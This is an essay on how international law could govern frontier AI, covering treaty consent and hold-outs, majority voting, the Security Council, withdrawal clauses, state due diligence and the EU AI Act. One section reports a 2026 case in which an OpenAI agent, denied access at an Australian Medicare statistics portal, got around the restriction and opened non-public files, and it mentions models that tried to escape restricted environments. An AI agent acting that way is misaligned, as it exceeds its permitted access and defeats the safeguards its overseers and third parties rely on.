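Guzman accepts that payments like this can fix the problem in theory. The patent agreement was adopted partly because rich countries offered better access to their markets in return. But bargaining gets harder as more states take part. Twenty-three states negotiated the original world trade agreement after the Second World War. By the time Guzman wrote, the World Trade Organization had 153 members, and the talks they had begun in 2001 had stalled.

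Consent is easier to get for frontier AI in one respect, because only a handful of states have to agree before a rule covers most of the leading developers. But if A's government believes that a lead in AI will decide who dominates the next century, no plausible sum from C's health ministry will persuade it to consent. The inducement would have to come from B, probably as equal limits on B's own developers.

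Guzman's fairly modest remedy is for states to give more weight to soft law that international organisations and tribunals produce without every member's agreement. For AI, this could help settle what evaluators should test for, but it probably wouldn't make a developer postpone a training run that its home government wanted to go ahead.

Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, calls the consensual structure of international law "somewhat precarious". He writes that critics have attacked it for ignoring inequalities of power and for its tension with democracy and human rights. His argument concerns global public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit everyone whether or not they help to provide them. These goods need cooperation from many states, but a consent requirement lets any of them refuse, so governments that want results look for other routes. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment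 on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, say that the article is mostly descriptive, but that Krisch is concerned that the move to informal institutions leads towards more hierarchical government. They share the worry that such institutions favour a few powerful states.

States choosing between a treaty that needs every state's consent and one that a majority can impose also have to consider what happens if there is no treaty. The United States and China may then settle the important questions between themselves, without giving small states a vote. A small state that dislikes majority voting might still prefer it to that outcome.

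### One hold-out among ten

Some invented numbers help to show how much a single refusal matters. Suppose ten states each have one frontier developer, and each developer has a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that harms all ten states. The evaluator rule cuts that chance to 0.2 percent. If the risks are independent and *j* states join, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

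P = 1 − 0.998^j × 0.98^(10 − j)

The annual chance of at least one disaster is about 18.3 percent with no members, 3.75 percent with nine, and 1.98 percent with all ten. Nine members therefore achieve almost 90 percent of the reduction that all ten would, which is a strong argument against waiting for the last signature. But the state that hasn't joined then accounts for more than half of the remaining risk. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 32 percent if that state stays out and 18 percent if it joins.

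The same numbers show why states refuse to join the treaty. Suppose each state would lose 100 units in a disaster and gives up 3 units a year if it joins. If all ten join, each can expect to lose about 5 units a year, including the 3 for joining, against 18.3 if none does. But once nine have joined, the tenth expects to lose 3.75 if it stays out and 5 if it joins. If no other state has joined, it expects to lose 18.3 by staying out and 19.8 by joining. It loses less by refusing in both cases, and the same is true of every other state. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, although all of them would be better off if they all cooperated.

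So far the developers have stayed where they are. Now suppose that some of them move to the hold-out, D, and go back to a 2 percent risk:

| Developers that move to D | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75% |
| 1 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 12.1% |
| 9 | 18.3% |

Once all nine developers have moved to D, the treaty has no effect, even though it still has nine members. It could even do harm. If D were so careless that each developer there carried a 3 percent risk, the total risk would be about 26 percent, well above the figure with no treaty.

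Real developers can't move that easily. They need chips, electricity and engineers, and A can keep regulating a company that remains its national. But if only three of the nine moved to D, the risk would still more than double.

The example also treats all ten states as equal, which is unrealistic. Suppose instead that one state's developers carry a yearly risk of 11 percent, those in each of the other nine carry 1 percent, and the rule still cuts each risk to a tenth. The total yearly risk is then about 2.9 percent if only one low-risk state stays out, but 11.8 percent if only the high-risk state does. Consent from the United States and China therefore matters far more than the number of signatures, and none of the 22 leaders who signed the Call for Control in September represented either country.

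It is also generous to assume that the developers' risks are independent. If every developer used the same flawed training method, they might all cause a disaster or all avoid one. The total risk would then be 2 percent whether there were no members or nine, because D's developer could cause the disaster by itself. Only the tenth signature would reduce the risk. A single refusal therefore does more damage when developers copy one another more.

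### Getting a hold-out to agree

Guzman describes an all-or-nothing clause, under which nobody is bound unless everybody joins. In the example with ten equal states, each would sign, because it would expect to lose 5 units with the agreement and 18.3 without it. But some states prefer no agreement, and under this clause any one of them could block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. A safer clause for the evaluator rule would require ratification only by A, B and a few other states that host large data centres, and let the rest join when they liked.

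Another method is to remove the option of carrying on as before. Iceland and other coastal states stopped foreign boats from fishing within 200 miles of their shores, which led the objectors to negotiate. The 1982 law of the sea convention then recognized such zones. The patent agreement worked similarly, because a country that refused it could not keep its place in the old trading system.

Guzman admits that this can feel like coercion. The Vienna Convention voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but not one obtained through economic pressure. Members of an AI treaty could therefore refuse to share chips with D until it joined, if their trade obligations allowed it. D's signature would be valid even if it signed reluctantly.

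Persuasion brought nearly every state into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. France and China did not join until 1992. The states most likely to refuse were the ones that most wanted the weapons. The same would be true of an AI treaty, because a government that cares little about frontier AI gives up almost nothing by signing.

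### Agreeing in advance to be outvoted

States sometimes consent in advance to a procedure that can bind them to obligations they later oppose. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has one of the strongest such procedures, allows its parties to adjust the reduction schedules for chemicals it already controls. They must first try for consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it.

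This let the parties move quickly. In 1990 they set 2000 as the date for phasing out the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and in 1992 they brought it forward to 1996 for developed countries. They have made such adjustments by consensus, without a vote, but the possibility of losing a vote gives a reluctant government a reason to compromise. Adding a new chemical, by contrast, takes an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it.

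An AI treaty could copy this division. The parties could cut the evaluator rule's threshold from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP by adjustment, but they would need an amendment to cover inference compute. The treaty could also cap each cut, so that B's parliament would know the largest cut it was accepting in advance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil under which the parties would review the threshold at least once a year. It also cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who think thresholds may need revision every couple of months. No parliament could ratify changes at that pace, so such frequent revision practically requires advance consent.

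The conferences of parties that make such decisions are essentially "international legislatures", according to *Collective Decision Making in International Governance*. The comparison fits the ozone adjustments, but many conferences work by consensus or can only make recommendations, as the Council of Europe's conference on AI would. The European Union goes furthest in using majority voting. Guzman notes that its members expanded it in 2009 because they thought unanimity had become too demanding after ten new countries joined.

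Tacit acceptance is a gentler method, in which silence counts as agreement. Under the 1974 convention on safety at sea, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping tonnage. Most such amendments don't bind a government that objects in time. The earlier convention of 1960 required two-thirds of the parties to actively accept each amendment, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold. The proposals weren't especially controversial, but governments didn't get round to accepting them.

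For AI, tacit acceptance would help when governments are slow to act, but not when they are unwilling. In July 2025, for example, the United States used a similar procedure to reject amendments to the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks. If A can opt out of each lower threshold, its developers can keep training at the old one, and B will probably opt out too. The ozone method is therefore better for the compute threshold, where one state's refusal weakens everyone's protection, though tacit acceptance would be good enough for the format of incident reports.

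### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can bind D without D's agreement, because D accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. In April 2004 the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution applies to India, Israel and Pakistan, even though they never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A committee collects reports on what states have done but can't punish anyone.

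A similar resolution on AI could order all UN members to prohibit unapproved training runs above 10^26 FLOP. That would close the gap D leaves in a treaty, at least formally. The Council would first have to find a threat to international peace, a term that Guzman thinks has real though vague limits. The risk of a model helping people to build biological weapons would plausibly qualify, but the risk of accountants losing their jobs would not.

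The veto is the larger obstacle. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and the United States and China could each block it, so the Council could impose a rule on every state except the two whose agreement matters most. Guzman cites a count of 477 binding resolutions since 1946, nearly all about particular conflicts, and observes that with few exceptions they targeted small, weak or unpopular states. An AI resolution would probably follow the same pattern, with the United States and China agreeing on a rule that suited them and then applying it to everyone else.

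The resolution would also be hard to undo if it had no end date, because any permanent member could veto its repeal. If the threshold turned out to be much too strict, a permanent member with a comfortable lead in AI could keep it in place for decades against the wishes of all other states. Any Council rule on compute should therefore expire after a few years unless the Council renews it.

### Withdrawal

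States can also withdraw their consent. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty on whatever terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party generally can't leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN secretary-general's office replied that North Korea would need the consent of every other party.

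North Korea had more freedom to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X lets a party leave "if it decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and explain what the events are. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

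Many states did not accept North Korea's withdrawal as valid, and some, including the United States, still treat the country as a party in breach. Their legal argument is reasonable, because a state shouldn't be able to rely on a notice it gave ten years earlier. But requiring a new three-month notice would only have delayed North Korea's exit until the middle of April 2003. Withdrawal doesn't cancel responsibility for earlier breaches, however, because the Vienna Convention preserves obligations that arose while the state was still a party.

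Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) examines how an AI treaty should end. He imagines that China and the members of NATO agree to cap training compute, while some weaker states stay outside. He assumes that nobody can physically switch off another state's chips, so states comply mainly to protect their reputations. He reviewed nine international arrangements and found no criteria for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for individual states that want to leave early.

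Several of those exits are discouraging. Japan gave notice that it was ending the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and number of warships, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles, also under a clause about extraordinary events. It has withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement twice. Part of the problem is that none of these withdrawals was illegal.

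Finke weighs possible conditions for raising the compute cap. A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers could spend the final year buying chips for the day the cap expires. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate test, but he admits that nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress. He therefore recommends a two-stage agreement. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the states couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

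If extending the cap in year five requires every party's consent, any party that wants it gone can end it by refusing, which is the hold-out problem again. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of the parties approve the next stage if full agreement seems too unlikely. Alternatively, the existing cap could stay in place until a majority voted to change it, as long as unhappy states could still withdraw.

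Finke proposes that a state withdrawing from the treaty give four months' notice and cite extraordinary events. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a state outside the treaty started building, members should be able to leave before it caught up. By his account, about 28 percent of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements are four months or shorter.

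That reasoning serves the interests of the state that wants to leave. The states that stay need longer notice so that they have time to change its mind or prepare for what it does next. A training run of 10^26 FLOP can take about a month, so a government that already had the data centres could give notice in January and have a much more powerful model by June. It would be reasonable to require four months' notice if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a large facility, and a year's notice otherwise. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up.

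Even without such a clause, a state might plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Finke thinks a likely case is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and parties who had read his paper would have foreseen this one. Judges are also reluctant to accept the plea. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of it to justify ending a treaty with Slovakia on building dams along the Danube.

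### Developers, and people with no developers

No rule of international law requires OpenAI or DeepSeek to agree before its home state ratifies a treaty. Daugirdas argues in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* that states keep power in practice as well as formally. More than 90 percent of international organisations gave private groups some form of access by about 2010, up from 56 percent in 1990, but states decide which groups get access and can reverse those decisions.

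Her best evidence comes from both frontier countries. In 2021 the Chinese government cracked down on its technology companies and wiped about a trillion dollars off their market value. In 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the administration objected to the company's limits on how its AI could be used. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said Anthropic doesn't get to "make the rules".

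These cases show that a home state can punish a developer, but not that it can regulate one well. A's officials will need the company's engineers to explain what the company is planning, and the company can lobby those 34 senators. So a treaty needs a good deal of cooperation from developers, even though it doesn't need their consent.

The International Labour Organization offers a precedent for giving companies a vote. Each country sends four delegates to its conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and a two-thirds majority can adopt a new labour treaty. Each state then decides whether to ratify it. An AI conference could borrow this design, but only a few countries have a frontier developer to send, and it is not obvious who would take the workers' seat, since patients and people whose jobs are at risk would both have a claim to it.

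Developing countries have good reasons to be wary of private funding. By 2012 the Gates Foundation had become the World Health Organization's second-largest contributor, and it decided which projects nearly all of its contributions would fund. Daugirdas describes how developing states then led the push for rules on the organisation's dealings with private groups. If AI companies paid for the treaty's evaluators, C might reasonably ask for similar rules before any money changed hands.

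People in countries without frontier developers have the weakest position. The evaluator rule can take effect without C's consent, and so can a bilateral deal between A and B that leaves C's hospitals exposed. Finke's imagined treaty starts with NATO and China, which leaves out India, Brazil and all of Africa. He expects the members to press other countries to sign, but the members would already have written the text.

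The ozone treaty's voting rule offers a partial remedy. If changes to the threshold needed separate majorities among states with frontier developers and states without them, C and similar countries could together block a weaker rule. But they could also block a necessary change, or sell their votes. A and B would probably resist giving them that power, although they might accept it for decisions to raise the threshold, where C has most to lose.

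Giving C's government a seat does not guarantee C's people a say. Daugirdas cites a count of 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. In an autocracy, an official can consent to a treaty without asking any of the patients the treaty is supposed to protect. Guzman accepts that this is a serious problem but sees no alternative to treating governments as representatives, unless international bodies are willing to examine how each government works. A treaty could take a smaller step, such as letting hospitals and patient groups submit evidence directly to the evaluators. A and B would have to agree to this, and some governments would object to their citizens having access they don't control.

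## Duties states already owe to prevent harm abroad

Even a state that joins no AI treaty must, under customary international law, take reasonable steps to stop activities under its control from seriously harming other states. Lawyers call this standard due diligence. It binds every state except those that objected persistently while the rule was forming. Courts developed the duty in disputes about fumes, naval mines and river water, so applying it to an AI agent takes some argument.

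### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States took the dispute to arbitration with Canada. The tribunal held in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the harm was "of serious consequence" and the evidence was "clear and convincing".

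The Corfu Channel case is a better precedent for harm involving computers than cases about pollution are. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. In 1949 it held Albania responsible anyway, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts against the rights of other states. It relied on evidence that Albania kept a close watch on the channel and that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines, and refused to assume that Albania knew about them just because they were in its waters.

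In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising two mills on the river between them. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina beforehand, but not that it had failed to prevent pollution. The only completed mill stayed open. The court also said that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project before allowing it if the project might seriously harm a neighbour.

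The International Court of Justice gives its fullest account of the duty in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. Some governments argued that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another, like the smelter's fumes. The court disagreed and applied the duty to the climate, even though every state contributes to the damage. Eye on ESG's *ICJ issues opinion on state obligations in respect of climate change* (2025) points out that the opinion is not legally binding and deals only with the obligations of states. But the opinion is the court's view of what the law already requires, so a government that ignores it takes a risk in any later case.

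Under the opinion, a state's duty includes regulating companies. Its rules must cover "public and private operators" within its jurisdiction or control, and it must monitor and enforce them. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* finds a similar statement in the court's reading of the Paris climate agreement. According to a University of Auckland commentary, the opinion pays relatively little attention to private actors overall, which has the advantage of keeping the focus on governments. The opinion gives OpenAI no duties. At most, it supports an argument that the United States has to regulate OpenAI. Even that argument extends the opinion, because the court was discussing harm to the environment, and C's hospital records are not part of the environment.

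### The parts of due diligence

Due diligence requires a state to do everything it reasonably can to prevent harm abroad. If it does, it has not broken the law even if a model causes damage there anyway. A state that did nothing can be in breach even if no damage occurs, because the court does not require damage before it finds a state responsible.

How hard a state must try depends first on the foreseeable risk. The court considers the probability and severity of harm together, and expects more of a state as either rises. Uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", a phrase the court took from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. A state must also seek out the scientific information it needs. This goes further than the Corfu Channel case, which depended on what Albania knew. If the Corfu Channel version of the duty were the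 only one that applied to AI, a government might be legally safer if it never asked its developers what their models could do, whereas under the environmental version its failure to ask would count against it.

A state's duty also depends on its capacity. The court expects a state to use "all the means at its disposal", and a rich state with experienced regulators has more means than a poor one. If B is a small country that recently leased land for a foreign company's data centre, it may have nobody who understands the training runs there. It would owe less than the United States does, but it would owe more as it hired people and collected taxes from the site.

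The measures must then be proportionate to the danger. They normally include legislation, a procedure for applying it and some real enforcement. The state should assess risky projects in advance and must sometimes notify and consult the countries they could affect. The cost of the measures also matters. The court does not use a formula, but a hypothetical example shows how cost and risk can be compared. Suppose an outside evaluation costs $20 million and would remove nearly all the risk from a training run. If the run has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage abroad, the expected damage is $100 million, and it seems careless not to require the evaluation. If the chance is 0.01 percent, the expected damage is $1 million, and a government could reasonably decide against requiring it.

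### A company's act and a state's failure

When a private group causes harm, a state can be responsible for the group's conduct as if it were the state's own, or only for failing to prevent it. In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice found no evidence that the militants had attacked on the state's behalf, so it did not treat the attack as Iran's own act. Iran was still responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The court treated the occupation as Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini had publicly approved of it and the authorities had kept it going.

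Attribution means legally treating conduct as a state's own, and it is hard to establish for a company's conduct. It generally requires that the company was exercising governmental powers, that the state directed or controlled the conduct, or that the state later adopted it. Funding alone is not enough. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that arming, training and funding the contra rebels did not make all their acts attributable to the United States. If the Pentagon told a developer to send an agent into a foreign network, the intrusion would be attributable to the United States. A defence contract with the same developer would not make the country answerable for everything the developer's models do.

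Under the climate opinion, a court often doesn't need to attribute a company's conduct to the state. It can look at whether the state failed to regulate the company with due diligence, because that failure is the state's own conduct. This suits AI quite well, because nobody has to work out what an agent intended or whether its developer approved. But the state is responsible only for its poor regulation and for damage with a "sufficiently direct and certain" link to it, which may be much less than all the damage the agent did.

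### The OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in Australia when an official statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, denied it access to some information. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, the agent got around the restriction and opened files that were not public. OpenAI was then training its models to answer questions about Australian health data. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patients' records. The models also used three other government websites, but officials said the models had viewed only public information there.

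OpenAI learned of the access in August and notified Australia on 10 September by writing to a general inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI says that its review found no evidence of access to patient records, and that its models "took actions we did not intend". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay. He also said that investigators would look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach. The government may also have to explain its conduct afterwards, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

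Neither BOL News nor Cyprus Mail suggests that American officials told OpenAI to enter the portal or approved of the intrusion later. Australia therefore could not treat the intrusion as an act of the United States and would have to argue that the United States had failed to prevent it.

That argument is contested because states disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace at all. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but listed this among voluntary norms. Britain argued in 2021 that this wording shows there is not yet enough state practice for a customary rule specific to cyberspace. Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts, and the United States has not publicly accepted such a rule as binding. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands say that the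 duty does bind. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of the law on cyber operations by independent experts, also treats the duty as binding, but only for serious harm, and most of its experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures.

Supporters of a binding duty argue that the Corfu Channel principle was never limited to the sea, so states shouldn't need a new rule for each new technology. Sceptics worry that harmful traffic can cross a country unnoticed, and that a government required to stop it might end up monitoring everyone's communications. This is a good reason for caution about ordinary hacking, but a weaker one for frontier AI, because a government can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city without monitoring anyone's communications.

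Australia's own past statements would create some difficulty for it. In 2017 it said that a state that knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory, and can end it, "should" take reasonable steps to do so. That wording is close to the voluntary norm, and it applies only to a state that already knows of the act.

Even if a court accepted the duty, a claim based on the actual harm would be weak, because opening some unpublished statistics is hardly "of serious consequence". The agent may not even have infringed Australia's rights, since international law has no general ban on one state reading another's secret files. Australia's lawyers would do better to argue from the risk, because the court says that a risk of serious harm is enough. An agent that gets around a refusal at a statistics portal might well do the same at a hospital.

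But it is unclear how much of that risk the US government could foresee in June. The developers' accounts of models that tried to escape restricted environments and get into outside systems date from July, according to *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?* (Lee, 2026). Officials may have known more than the public did, but Australia would have to prove it. The late warning raises the same problem. OpenAI knew in August, but the duty to notify falls on states, and the United States could hardly pass on a warning it had not received.

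The United States could not argue that it lacked the capacity to act, because it has legal power over OpenAI and more expertise in AI than almost any other government. Whether it had taken reasonable measures is more debatable. It could point to its federal law against unauthorised access to computers and to California's statute on frontier models. Australia could reply that no federal statute required developers to keep agents in training away from live government websites, or to tell a foreign government promptly when an agent got into its site.

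The United States therefore probably did not breach any duty in June 2026. The harm was too small, what the government knew is too uncertain, and the duty is in dispute. The United States would find it harder to defend itself over a similar intrusion in 2027, especially one that reached patient records. The court expects more of a state once new knowledge about a danger is available, and newspapers around the world reported Albanese's announcement.

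According to these reports, Albanese took his complaint to Altman, not to the American government. This was probably the quickest way to get answers. But if governments treat each incident as a matter between themselves and a company, they will build up very little evidence that the company's home state owes them anything under customary international law.

### How international lawyers apply existing law to AI

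Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under Barack Obama. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that technology leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it.

Koh also belongs to a group of lawyers who decided not to wait for governments to agree on the law of cyberspace. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* describes how they formed the Oxford Process during the COVID-19 pandemic and published several statements on how international law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatories. They plan to address AI too. Their first statement, in May 2020, said that a state must take all feasible measures against a cyber operation from its territory if it knows, or should know, that the operation will harm health-care facilities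 abroad. That text strongly favours C's hospitals. But the signatories were lawyers acting for themselves, so the statement isn't state practice, and governments that doubt the duty don't have to accept it.

An article in Just Security argues that existing international law already applies to AI. For example, the principle of non-intervention forbids states from using AI to influence each other's elections or to organise malicious cyber operations against critical sectors. This covers governments that deliberately misuse AI, but it wouldn't help Australia, because no government was trying to interfere. The article concedes that there are few ways to enforce the law.

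In Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, the German law professor Silja Vöneky says that states must protect the right to life as well as respect it, and therefore have to regulate massive risks even when the probability is low or unclear. Basing the duty on human rights avoids the argument about cyberspace, but governments disagree about how far their human rights duties extend beyond their borders, and the patients in C live outside A. Vöneky wants states to start negotiating treaties. She thinks the law has not settled whether the company, the state or both would pay for a cross-border disaster.

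Lee, a law professor in Seoul, sees a different weakness. Regulators have generally treated AI as a tool, with humans responsible for what it does, and he thinks this works only while the tool stays within the limits humans set. He is right that it is harder to blame an individual when the tool exceeds those limits. This is less of a problem for due diligence, because a state can fail to control a dangerous activity, such as operating a dam that bursts, whether or not anyone intended the result. Lee regards emergency channels such as the US–China hotline as perhaps the minimum that countries can agree on for now. A hotline would be a sensible way for those two governments to warn each other, but it would not include other countries such as Australia.

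El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA* raises the possibility that a custom specific to AI is forming, because so many laws, principles and standards now cover the same ground. It also reports an open letter of 14 September 2026 in which Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called voluntary self-regulation insufficient and asked for independent verification and incident reporting. On the same day, Donald Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Such a statement from the head of the main frontier state makes it hard to find the shared belief in a legal duty that custom requires.

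### Why the duty gives no threshold or licence

If the duty does apply to AI, it could require a lot of D. A government that hosts frontier developers would need laws that cover them and officials who enforce those laws. It would have to find out what the models can do, assess the risk of large projects before they start, and warn other states of serious dangers. According to the International Court of Justice, non-binding standards can help show what counts as reasonable, so promises like those in the Paris Call might eventually help a court judge whether a state acted reasonably. The court also said that a state outside the climate treaties must show that its own policies meet its customary duties. By analogy, if most states with frontier developers had joined an AI treaty but D had not, D would have to explain why its own arrangements were good enough.

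These duties don't set numerical thresholds such as 10^26 FLOP. In the Trail Smelter case, the general duty required Canada to prevent serious damage. The tribunal also limited how much sulphur the smelter could emit per hour, but its power to do so came from the consent of the United States and Canada, which had asked it in a 1935 agreement to decide what regime the smelter should follow.

Due diligence also varies with each state's capacity and circumstances, whereas a threshold is useful mainly because it is the same for everyone. The court lets each state decide what an environmental impact assessment must contain. D could therefore adopt capability tests instead of a compute threshold, or set a threshold ten times as high, and still reasonably argue that it had met its duty.

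The court could be fairly strict about the climate because it regarded the risk as "indisputably established" and had decades of scientific reports to rely on. Even then, Judge Georg Nolte stressed that science cannot determine the extent of a state's wrongdoing, according to Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*. Estimates of the danger from AI vary much more. El Espectador reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent, while many other researchers consider the idea fanciful. In the example of the $20 million evaluation, two governments could make honest estimates and reach opposite conclusions about whether to require it.

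A licence is even harder to base on a customary duty, because it needs an office with the authority to grant or refuse it, and the duty creates none. If A neglects the duty, its developer can still start an unapproved training run, and a court might find years later that A should have stopped it. The duty to cooperate doesn't create a licensing office either. The court said that states must make good-faith efforts towards collective action on the climate but need not conclude treaties.

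## One state's law applied to developers abroad

A government can apply its own law to foreign AI developers if it has a recognised link to what they do. This lets it require them to take more care without waiting for their home state to do its duty. The European Union has gone furthest with this, through the AI Act.

### Grounds for making law, and why they stop at the border

The link between a state and a foreign developer can be territory, nationality or effects. Territory is the least disputed basis, and it covers the sale of a product designed and built elsewhere. Governments have argued for about eighty years over effects, the most disputed basis.

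The dispute over applying competition law abroad began in 1945, when an American appeals court ruled that several foreign aluminium producers had broken US law by agreeing, through a Swiss company, to limit their output. The court reasoned that the producers had meant to affect imports into the United States and had done so. Other governments resented American courts policing business deals made outside America, and in 1980 Britain passed a law that let ministers forbid companies to give documents to foreign authorities. In 1988 the European Court of Justice took a more cautious approach in a case against wood pulp producers from outside the European Community who had coordinated their prices. The court treated this as conduct in Europe because the producers had carried out their agreement by selling pulp to European customers.

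A rule on selling AI models in Europe has the same firm legal basis as jurisdiction in the wood pulp case. A rule on harm in Europe would also cover a developer that sells nothing there but whose AI agent hacks into a Spanish hospital's systems. That developer's government would be more likely to object.

None of these grounds lets officials act in another country. Two states can make law for the same company, since it can usually obey both. But foreign officials who seize a server or arrest an engineer are using powers that belong to the local authorities. In 1960 Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann, one of the main organisers of the Holocaust, in Buenos Aires and flew him to Israel for trial. Few people doubted that he should face a court, but the UN Security Council still asked Israel to make "appropriate reparation" to Argentina. Similarly, the EU can order a company to give it access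 to a model stored in a Texas data centre, and fine the company in Europe if it refuses, but it can't send inspectors into the building without American permission.

### What the AI Act requires of a foreign developer

Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, applies the act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that sells subscriptions in Portugal therefore has duties under EU law for tests it runs in San Francisco. Article 2 also covers foreign companies whose AI systems (products built on models) produce output that is used in the EU. An Indian company that scores job applications for a Dutch employer could fall under the act without selling any software in Europe.

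A developer from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market (with an exception for some open-source models). The representative keeps the technical documentation and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must stop representing the developer if it believes the developer is breaking the act, and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in the EU, but the fines for breaking the rules on models fall on the developer, and the representative may have few assets.

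All providers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the act identifies mainly by training compute, must also address risks of large-scale harm such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The act requires them to evaluate and adversarially test these models, and a voluntary code of practice adds the expectation that outsiders will do some of this work. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters the act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts to test them, which slightly overstates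 the legal requirement.

Most of the large American developers have signed that code. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are among the signatories, but Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Meta must still obey the act but has to find its own way of showing that it does.

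Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering corrections, restricting a model's sale and imposing fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. If it appoints outside experts, it must check their independence, including any contracts with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

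Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings, allow it at least 21 days to answer them in writing, and give it access to the file, although only the developer's outside lawyers and experts may see some of the confidential documents. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings.

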